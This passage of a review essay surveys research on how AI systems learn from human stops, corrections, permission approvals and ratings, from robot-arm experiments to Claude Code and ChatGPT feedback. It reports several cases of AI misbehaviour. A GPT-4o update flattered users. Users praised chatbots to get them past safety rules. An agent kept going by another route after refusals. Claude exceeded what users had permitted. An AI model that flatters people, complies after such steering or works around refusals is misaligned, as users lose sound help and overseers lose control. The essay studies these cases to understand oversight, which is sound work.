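Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing lava. The simulated person could switch it off or give one of a few corrections. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching off was the best choice. A robot that considered only the off command learned that stopping was better than carrying on. A robot that also considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, where a correction was the best choice, the person's choice not to switch the robot off showed how much they wanted it to reach the goal.

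The robot that took account of meta-choice made better decisions in new layouts, and its advantage grew with β₀. But when the simulated person chose between kinds of feedback at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice drew badly wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose poorly. Apart from that test, the simulated people chose exactly as the model describes, so the experiment shows only how much information a choice of feedback could contain in principle.

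Leaving out effort matters more here than it does with a single off switch, because some kinds of feedback take much more work than others. Suppose a robot is about to put some mugs on the wrong shelf. Its owner values that outcome at −1.5, stopping the robot at 0, and getting the mugs on the right shelf at +1. The effort of pressing the stop button subtracts 0.1, and the effort of guiding the robot's arm to the right shelf subtracts 1.5. The owner presses the button, because stopping the robot leaves them with −0.1 and correcting it leaves them with −0.5.

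If the owner stopped the arm instead of guiding it, a robot that ignored effort would infer that the owner would rather have the mugs left out than put on the right shelf. Guiding the arm takes 1.4 units more effort than stopping it, so a robot that accounted for effort would infer only that the right shelf was worth less than 1.4 units more to the owner than stopping. If the owner did guide the arm, the robot would learn that the right shelf was worth at least 1.4 units more. The extra effort is informative because the owner could have chosen the easier option.

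### A robot that models the effort of taking over

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put effort directly into a robot's model of its supervisor. In their method, which is short for Model-based Intervention Learning, the person can take over the controls at any time. The probability that they do is

P(takes over) = Φ((Q_person − Q_robot − c) / σ)

Q_person is the value of the action the person would take, and Q_robot is the value of the action they expect the robot to take. The effort of taking over is c, and σ is the amount of random error. This is a probit model. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because a broken jar would be a bigger loss.

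The formula resembles the one for the off switch, but two differences change what the AI can infer from silence. First, the alternative to the robot's plan is now whatever the person could do themselves, so someone who is bad at operating the robot may leave a poor plan alone because they couldn't do better. Second, the person has to decide before they see the robot's next action. If they expect the robot to slow down near the jar and it speeds up, their silence is evidence about what they think of slowing down, not speeding up.

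The inference also depends on how the random errors are distributed. In the off-switch example, where the plan was worth either −0.5 or +0.5, a stop could never raise the chance that the plan was bad above 88%. With normally distributed errors, as in the probit model, there is no such limit. If σ is 0.9, which gives about the same amount of error, a stop with a cost of 3 would raise the chance to 98%. How strong the evidence from a very costly act is therefore depends on how often people take such actions by mistake, and an AI will have seen few examples from which to learn this.

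The robot uses the formula to learn both from takeovers and from moments when the person does nothing. It trains one neural network to act as the person would and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. It then adjusts both networks to predict when the person took over, and also adjusts the first to predict what the person did. The robot doesn't need the values themselves, because the model assumes that the person is more likely to choose better actions, according to a fixed rule. Differences in value therefore appear as differences in how often the person would choose each action.

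Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method in simulation on a lunar landing and three robot-arm tasks. After a single round of training, it matched or beat all five alternatives they tried. In a longer test on two of the four tasks, the robot took no more than ten rounds to match the simulated expert that was correcting it, and then outperformed the expert. The test favoured the method, because the simulated expert decided when to intervene using the same formula that the robot assumed.

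The experiments with people are better evidence that the formula describes real behaviour. In one, a person with a game controller supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while robots using other methods barely improved. In a separate study, ten participants were in control about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a constant guess that they would do nothing.

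Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, so these results don't show that they measured effort. Their settings ranged from 3 for the lunar landing to 150 for pressing a button, but taking over from the button-pressing robot wasn't fifty times as much work. The numbers differ because each task has its own scale for value, and σ varied from 1 to 200 for the same reason. In the simulations, they also used c to keep the expert from intervening more than 30% of the time, and many combinations of cost and stakes can produce the same frequency of interventions.

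### When silence isn't approval

The threshold rule assumes that people speak up when something is wrong. Some people instead respond when something is right, like dog trainers who give a treat for a correct response and nothing for a wrong one. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which the meaning of silence depends on such habits. The model has one parameter for how often the person misjudges an action, one for how often they say nothing when they think an action is right, and one for how often they say nothing when they think it is wrong.

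Suppose a person misjudges one action in ten, praises 90% of the actions they think are right and criticises 10% of those they think are wrong. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was right from 50% to 18%. Silence would raise that chance to 82% if the person instead praised 10% and criticised 90%, and would leave it at 50% if they praised and criticised at the same rate.

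Loftin and colleagues asked people to teach simple behaviours to a virtual agent over the internet. In 125 of 227 sessions, people mostly praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they responded to both, in 3 they rarely responded at all, and in only 6 did they mostly criticise wrong actions and ignore correct ones. An agent that took silence as approval would have been right about very few of these teachers. People who supervise a competent agent probably behave differently, since praising every correct action would soon become tedious. It is safer for the agent to learn each person's habits, as one of the study's algorithms did during training.

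An AI could instead announce how it will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 people who judged the moves in videos of Pac-Man. Without instructions about silence, people said nothing about roughly 30% of moves. The researchers then told half the people that silence would mean the move was fine, and the other half that it would mean the move could have been better. The table shows the average scores of a program that learned to play with the help of their judgements.

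| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| People given no rule about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

Neither announcement improved on people's own habits. Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback clearly less useful, perhaps because it encouraged them to leave reasonable moves unmarked.

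Silence also depends on whether people think the AI will learn from an objection. In the first example, a programmer with a cost of 1 lets a plan worth −0.5 run. But if one stop would prevent the agent from running the plan ten times, it would avert a total harm of 5, well above the cost of stopping. The threshold for stopping a plan then moves from −1 to −0.1. The plans that the programmer lets run have an average value of +0.74 instead of +0.29, and only 7% of them are harmful. If the agent has ignored earlier objections, the programmer has no reason to consider future repeats of the plan, and silence is again weak evidence.

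Treating silence as approval can also mislead an AI when supervisors react late. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) trained a car using both a driver's takeovers and the periods when the driver left it alone, which they treated as a sign that it was doing well enough. It learned to avoid collisions with about one minute of expert driving. But when Zhu and colleagues applied this method to their highway task, where supervisors often reacted late, the car crashed or left the road on every drive. It had learned that the bad driving before each late takeover was acceptable. Real supervisors also depart from the threshold rule in other ways. *Q-OIL* (2026), for example, predicts takeovers from a lack of recent progress instead of a single bad action.

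Even if people followed the rule perfectly, an AI shouldn't make silence its goal. If intervening has a cost of 1, the person stays silent about both a plan worth −0.9 and a plan worth +2, so an agent that only tried to avoid stops would have no reason to prefer the better plan. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, showed this with a simulated spacecraft and an automated supervisor that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A program that learned only to avoid being stopped did so by never going near the ground.

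Pronovost and colleagues got better results by starting with a program that had some prior knowledge of landing and using the stops to adjust it. The improvement was largest when the supervisor tolerated big mistakes and silence was least informative. When they started with a program that had learned only from stops, the same method left the success rate almost unchanged, at about 50%.

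## Are real interventions and corrections reliable?

Suppose a passenger sees a self-driving car heading for a cyclist, grabs the wheel and steers into a hedge. The car should learn that its course was dangerous, but not that it should steer into hedges. The timing of an intervention can be good evidence that something is wrong even if the person's next action is a poor guide to the right one. Researchers have studied both the timing of interventions and the actions that follow, mostly with people supervising robot arms.

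### When do people step in?

For *Q-OIL*, eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three handling tasks. They could take over at any moment with a hand controller. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps of data.

To tell good moments from bad ones, the researchers trained a separate program to do each task well, and used its estimates of how valuable each situation was. The robot earned a reward only for finishing, so

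value ≈ γ^(steps left to finish)

where γ is slightly less than 1. Value rises as the robot gets closer to finishing and falls if, say, it drops what it is carrying.

When people stepped in, the robot's actions were about as good as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. But value tended to level off or fall shortly before a takeover. This is a problem for the threshold rule and for Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, which both judge each moment separately.

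The researchers then built a model that predicts a takeover when the robot has made too little progress over the last few steps. The best-fitting version measured progress over the last nine steps and used a threshold of −0.158, so it predicted takeovers after setbacks rather than mere pauses. The table shows how well it predicted takeovers in held-out data.

| What the prediction relies on | Predicted takeovers that happened | Takeovers that it predicted |
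|---|---|---|
| Recent lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| A single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random guesses at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Lack of progress was the best predictor, although single bad actions also did better than chance. The figures imply that the progress model flagged about 29% of all moments and 61% of takeovers, so a takeover roughly doubles the chance that the robot had just had a setback. Takeovers are useful evidence of a setback, but about 39% of them happened when the model flagged none.

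The finding may also partly reflect the participants' instructions. The researchers say participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may be what they were told to do.

### People expect more of a competent robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Yale studied people who corrected a real robot arm by taking hold of it and moving it. Each of the 60 people supervised 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. The robot's planned path led to the right place 75% of the time for half the people and 25% of the time for the other half.

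The robot also moved in one of three ways. It took a direct path, exaggerated its path so that its destination was obvious early on, or hid its destination by heading somewhere else first. Ten people saw each combination of competence and movement. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it was following a script and everyone got the full bonus.

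People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and so correct it later. When the robot took a direct path, people stepped in with an average of 14% of the path left if it was competent and 5% if it wasn't. When it made its destination obvious, the figures were 16% and 4%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue is another possible reason. People made about 47 corrections each to the incompetent robot and about 18 to the competent one, and someone who has to correct most attempts might save effort by waiting until the arm is close to the board and needs only a short push.

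People's threshold for stepping in seems to depend on the robot's record. As a robot improves, people may start to correct it on weaker grounds. A robot that assumed a fixed threshold would conclude that its mistakes were becoming more blatant.

At least 59 of the 539 corrections to the competent robot (11%) also interrupted attempts that would have succeeded, because its planned paths led to only 480 failures in total. A correction was still strong evidence, since it could raise the chance that the robot was about to fail from 25% to as much as 89%.

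### What the timing adds

The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections that 120 people made in the same shape-placing task. They estimated where the shape belonged in three ways: from the timing alone, from where the person took hold of the arm and how they first moved it, and from both together.

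For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, the combined estimate was more accurate than either of the others. When the researchers included later corrections, the combined estimate was less accurate than the one from the person's grip and first movement alone. Once the person had let go, timing did not improve the estimate, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

The benefit of timing was limited to a minority of corrections. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the corrections from the first 90% of the path, which left only 876. About three-quarters of all corrections must have come in the last tenth, when the robot had almost completed the mistaken movement.

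Wang and Fitzgerald turned each of these corrections into a set of comparisons. One set assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse in the person's eyes, so that each moment before the intervention was better than the next. Another assumed that each point on the person's corrected path was better than the matching point on the path the robot had planned. Both trained a value function V with a probit model, like the one in *MILE*:

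P(a is preferred to b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

Here σ is again the amount of random error.

| Comparisons used | Error in estimating the goal | Error in predicting when the person would step in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| After the intervention | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |

The goal error in the table measures the mismatch between the estimated and correct locations. What people did after stepping in better predicted what they wanted, while the robot's earlier behaviour better predicted when they would step in. A model that used both kinds of comparison did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it hadn't trained on.

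When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the values leading up to an intervention, most of the models predicted its timing less accurately. This fits the claim in *Q-OIL* that people respond to a trend. But the three Yale papers draw on the same series of experiments, so they count as one source of evidence.

The goal estimates would probably be worse in practice, because Wang and Fitzgerald trained the models with the correct goals, which a robot learning a new task wouldn't have. They also didn't use the learned values to train a robot, so it isn't known whether those values would improve its behaviour.

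### Is what people do next any better?

To measure the quality of people's corrections, the researchers behind *Q-OIL* compared each action with the best one available in the same situation:

inefficiency = steps to finish after the person's action / steps to finish after the best action

The average was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations. If the best action would leave the robot 10 steps from finishing, an average intervention would leave it about 32 steps away.

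Reliability also depends on whether the person's action was better than the robot's. The share of corrections in which it was better ranged from 51.8% for the least accurate participant, barely above chance, to 69.9% for the most accurate. Of the whole stretches of human control, 83% made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30% left the robot further from finishing than when the person took over.

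These figures may understate people's skill. The scores come from another program's estimates, which could be too low for strategies that the program seldom used. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the program had learned to grasp it from the right. The researchers found that people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned. The inefficiency measure also penalizes delays heavily near the end of a task, when a few extra steps can double or triple the ratio.

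The inefficiency people showed in *Q-OIL* is compatible with the Yale experiments, where people nearly always let go of the arm in the right place, because someone can take an inefficient path and still end up where they meant to. The Yale task also had one correct destination that everyone could see, and people moved the arm directly instead of through a hand controller. A robot should probably give more weight to where a correction ends than to each movement along the way.

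Although the sample was small, interventions were less efficient than demonstrations for all eight participants. If there were no real difference, that would happen by chance only once in 256 times, so the direction of the result is fairly secure for similar people. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the gap between the best and worst participants suggests that another eight might have produced quite different averages. The participants were also experienced operators working in simulation, which is very different from programmers interrupting a coding agent, the case covered in the next section.

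### Learning from clumsy corrections

Earlier work put more trust in what people did after taking over. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, had a robot imitate its past experience, giving high weight to human takeovers and low weight to the robot's own actions just before them. The method's success rate was 8% higher than the best alternative's in simulation and 27% higher on real robots.

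They reasoned partly that people take over in difficult situations, where the robot most needs examples. This is a reason to give takeovers more weight even if they are no more accurate than other feedback. Their data also came only from attempts that eventually succeeded, which excluded the takeovers that went badly wrong.

*Q-OIL* treats a takeover as a suggestion about what to try. The robot learns mainly by trial and error, with a small bonus for the actions people took while in control and a mild push to imitate them. If those actions don't help, the reward for finishing the task can outweigh the bonus.

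A bonus of this kind has an obvious danger. The robot might come to value the mistakes that lead people to step in, and so learn to get stuck. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of how good each action is. The task estimate counts only the reward for finishing. The optimistic estimate, which guides the robot's choices, learns to match

reward + bonus if a person was in control + γ × task estimate for the next step

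The last term contains no bonus, so the bonus raises the value of the person's action but not of the robot's earlier actions that led to the takeover. In simulation, the robot's success rate was stable over a fifty-fold range of bonus sizes, but with only one estimate, the success rate fell as the bonus grew. The bonus also matters less over time, because people step in less often as the robot improves.

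Four people tested the method against alternatives on two simulated tasks, and it had the highest success rate. On a real robot arm, with one person supervising three tasks, it raised success rates by 10–50% and reduced human effort by almost 30%. In another simulation, the researchers varied the quality of the corrections. Plain imitation was competitive when the corrections were perfect, and the new method's advantage was largest when they were worst. So the best weight for a correction depends on the skill of the person who made it, which a robot can't infer from their effort.

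### Does more effort mean better corrections?

If costly signals are more reliable, corrections made with more effort should be more precise. Wang and colleagues had the data to check this. They measured effort by the total force a person applied to the robot's joints during a correction, and precision by how close the robot's gripper ended up to the correct position and angle. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if more effort always meant more precision and 0 if they were unrelated.

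| Robot's movement | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Destination hidden | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Destination obvious | 0.01 | 0.07 |

All six correlations are positive, but they are so small that a robot would gain almost nothing by giving more weight to harder pushes. Wang and colleagues take them as support for the common assumption that precision requires effort, but even for the largest, differences in effort account for only about 3% of the differences in precision, when both are measured by rank. Only the two largest are clearly distinguishable from zero, and that assumes that corrections by the same person are independent, which they probably aren't.

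In this experiment, people also had to push harder or for longer if the robot was further from the right hole, so a forceful correction could mean that the error was large, or that the person was careful or clumsy.

The demonstrations in *Q-OIL* seem to fit the claim better, since demonstrating a whole task usually takes more work than briefly taking over from the robot, and people acted more efficiently when demonstrating. But the difference could have nothing to do with effort, because a person giving a demonstration can plan from the start, while a person taking over has to work from wherever the robot's mistakes have left things.

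### Comparing kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of feedback types in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, but they used no human feedback. They generated six types artificially for ten simulated tasks, mostly walking, swimming or driving, and then trained programs on each type separately.

| Feedback | How the researchers generated it |
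|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted stretches of behaviour into ten bands by their true reward |
| Comparison | Chose the stretch with the higher true reward, leaving out near ties |
| Correction | Had expert programs start from the same situation, and kept the best result only if it beat the original |
| Demonstration | Used the same expert behaviour, but compared it with random behaviour instead of the original |

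The other two types described or compared groups of similar situations. The descriptions generally produced the best results, but demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Ratings and comparisons gave more accurate estimates of the reward than corrections and demonstrations did, but a more accurate estimate didn't reliably produce a better-performing program.

When Metz and colleagues added errors of similar size to each type of feedback, estimates from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those from demonstrations. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the programs that learned from corrections. The researchers suspect the error kept these programs from giving too much weight to small differences.

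These results show how useful each type of feedback could be if people gave every type accurately, or with equally large errors, but not which type people give most accurately. Every simulated correction improved on the original behaviour because the researchers discarded the ones that didn't, whereas real people in *Q-OIL* often chose worse actions than the robot.

The comparison also didn't account for the effort each type of feedback takes. It used about 10,000 examples of each type, but if a correction takes a person thirty seconds and a rating takes five, 10,000 corrections take as long as 60,000 ratings. A robot's owner with limited time would want to know which of those was more useful.

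### Clumsy corrections as evidence of dissatisfaction

Someone who sees interventions as costly signals could reply that what we can infer from a takeover depends on why the person acted, and little on how well they steer. A passenger who grabs the wheel and steers into a hedge has driven badly, but they wouldn't have grabbed it unless they thought something was badly wrong.

This reply is largely right, and the evidence on timing supports it. Takeovers in *Q-OIL* were about twice as likely as other moments to follow a setback, and most corrections of the competent robot at Yale may have been justified. Clumsiness could even strengthen the evidence, because people who know they are bad at operating a robot should leave it alone unless it is in serious trouble. But the participants in *Q-OIL* whose actions were worse than the robot's nearly half the time may not have known how bad they were.

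The reply supports giving weight to the decision to step in, but gives no reason to copy the movements that follow. It also doesn't show which of the robot's actions the person disliked. In *Q-OIL*, the robot's last action before a takeover was usually no worse than normal, so a robot that lowered its rating of only that action would often penalise the wrong one. It would do better to lower its rating of the whole stretch of behaviour before the takeover.

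### The missing experiment

No study appears to have directly tested whether a sending cost makes feedback more reliable, which would require varying that cost while holding judging effort fixed. In the Yale experiments, people used as much force as they chose or needed to, and in *Q-OIL* the cost of taking over was the same throughout.

The shape-placing task would suit such a test. On every attempt, a computer could pause the robot halfway along its path and ask the person whether it was heading for the right hole. The computer could then tell them how long they would have to hold a button to free the arm, with the delay chosen at random from, say, zero, five and twenty seconds. Everyone would have watched the same movements and answered before learning the delay. A delay would work better than a stiffer arm, which would also be harder to place precisely.

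Participants would need a real stake in the outcome, such as a small payment for each shape in the right hole. If the threshold rule is correct, longer delays should lead to fewer interventions, and a larger share of those should be justified. People should also let more failures happen that they saw coming. The recorded verdicts would show how often people didn't intervene because it was too much trouble.

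A second group could learn how long the delay would be before they saw the robot move. If their verdicts were more accurate when the delay was long, the delay would be making them look more carefully. A long delay could just as plausibly make them less careful, since someone who already knows they won't bother to intervene has little reason to watch.

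## How much do ratings and approvals reveal?

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most commands are safe. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The figure also leaves out people who no longer see the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

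To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check that uses an AI model to review each command blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed 6 that they refused.

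About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real programmers may check commands more carefully. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check refused, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version of the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's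 own staff.

Developers report similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 people who use AI agents in software work. Fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not clearly different. An agent that learned a single rationality parameter, β, for each person would therefore give too much weight to a careful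 code reviewer's approvals.

### What one click is worth

Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and people refuse 13.6% of those, as the testers did, and 3% of routine ones, as Claude Code's users do overall. By Bayes' rule, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%, while a refusal raises it to about 4.4%. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different people doing different work.

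The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last row uses a study in which both rates come from the same people.

| Who is reviewing | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Risk after approval | Risk after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 3% (real users) | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 3% (real users) | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% (real users) | 0.98% | 1.7% |
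| People supervising a simulated assistant | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.43% | 9.3% |

At the testers' overall rates, a refusal is stronger evidence than an approval, but more than 95% of refused commands would still be harmless. The agent would learn about 0.0015 bits from each click, less than 2% of what it would learn from a perfect reviewer. About six approvals of the same command, from people who judged it independently, would halve the risk.

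The people in the last row took part in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In one arm, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day of errands and travel, allowing or denying each of its 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People refused most of these and few of the others, so their approvals would lower a 1% risk to less than 0.5%.

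Yan's test was easier, which explains part of the difference. The study took about 11 minutes, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went too far, which gave people a reason to keep looking. Whether an action counts as overreach is also partly a matter of taste. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport, although nobody had asked it to.

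### Is the problem free clicks or unread prompts?

All the feedback in the table took one click to send, so the effort of sending it can't explain why some of it was worth so much more. The effort that went into judging is a better explanation.

Approving a plan in Claude Code also takes about as much effort as approving a permission prompt, but a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most permission prompts show one line of raw code. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever the script contains. The user would have to read the script to judge the command, and charging them for the click would not tell them what the script does.

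The comparison between plans and prompts isn't a clean test, though, because plans may have faults more often than single commands, and people may reject a plan simply to ask for changes. Refusing a command can also delay the work, which gives people a reason to approve it even when they have read the prompt.

A training experiment in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) comes closer to separating the judgement from the message. An AI model read each answer to a mathematics problem and wrote two pieces of feedback at the same time, one in an ordinary user's casual style and one in a professional reviewer's precise style. Training on the casual feedback raised a second model's accuracy from 27% to 32.8%, and training on the professional feedback raised it to 35.3%. The casual feedback kept most of the benefit because it came from the same reading of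 the answer. Real users' feedback may be worse because they often haven't read the answer that carefully.

### What an approval permits

Even a careful approval may cover less than an AI assumes. The earlier version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might count a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or count the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

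Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people also click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One developer they interviewed turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. A single "deny" button doesn't show whether the person objects to one command or to its purpose.

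### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. But interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

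Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when necessary. If so, interruptions replace some of the refusals that experienced users no longer give. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have supervised differently from the start. The data also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moment.

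If an agent counted every interruption as a failure, it would conclude that it served experienced users almost twice as badly as new ones, even though the experienced users trusted it with more.

Many interruptions don't express disapproval at all. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by their apparent cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
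| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons account for 19% of interruptions and imply no fault in the agent's work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said that it was about to run a risky command. An interruption is therefore better evidence that the agent and the user see the task differently than that the agent is about to do something dangerous. The user's next message will usually show which it is.

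Stopping Claude Code takes only a moment, so if users were always watching, their silence would be good evidence that they were content. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when needed, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. A silent user may therefore be following every step or not watching at all.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

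In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The assessment did not determine how much of the problem came from the clicks.

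Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, said it felt slightly off, though none explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' many quick reactions than to the testers' few careful ones. The testers turned out to be closer to the truth, and OpenAI later called its decision wrong.

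The users may simply have enjoyed the answers, and needn't have been lying or clicking at random. A sending cost might not have helped, because someone delighted by a flattering reply could well have accepted the cost of saying so. Finding out whether the advice was any good would have taken longer. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

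Users can also praise a model to steer it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chatbot conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read the conversations and saw users praising the model for answering improper requests, and sometimes encouraging it while trying to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. A model that learned to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to comply with such requests.

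### Are written complaints more useful?

Writing a complaint takes more effort than giving a thumbs-down and lets the user explain what was wrong. When Liu, Zhang and Choi trained a model on answers rewritten in response to users' complaints, it improved on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that complaints are useful but that AI judges overlook the benefit. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision informed by the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the larger model's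 cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

These figures are uncertain because another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts matched those of human annotators only weakly. They matched well in a second test, which used errors that the researchers had a model plant. Feedback helped there too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. But the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback drew on exact information about what was wrong, which real users often lack.

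Complaints also mix faults with personal wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 48% qualified. The rest were like a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, which is useful for serving that user but not for correcting the recipe.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

In a test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If their errors were independent and equally common on both days, each choice would have matched the person's settled preference about 80% of the time.

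People repeated their choice in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be chance because there were so few comparisons, but we would expect it if a label can show how strongly people feel even when they give up nothing by choosing it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found larger contradictions in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100, and a reworded version a score of 0. When someone rated two requests that meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

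Carelessness probably explains some of this. Wu and colleagues discarded 251 responses to their survey because people had finished it too quickly, and kept only 203. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks. They argue that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Judging more carefully can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist, though it might help someone form one.

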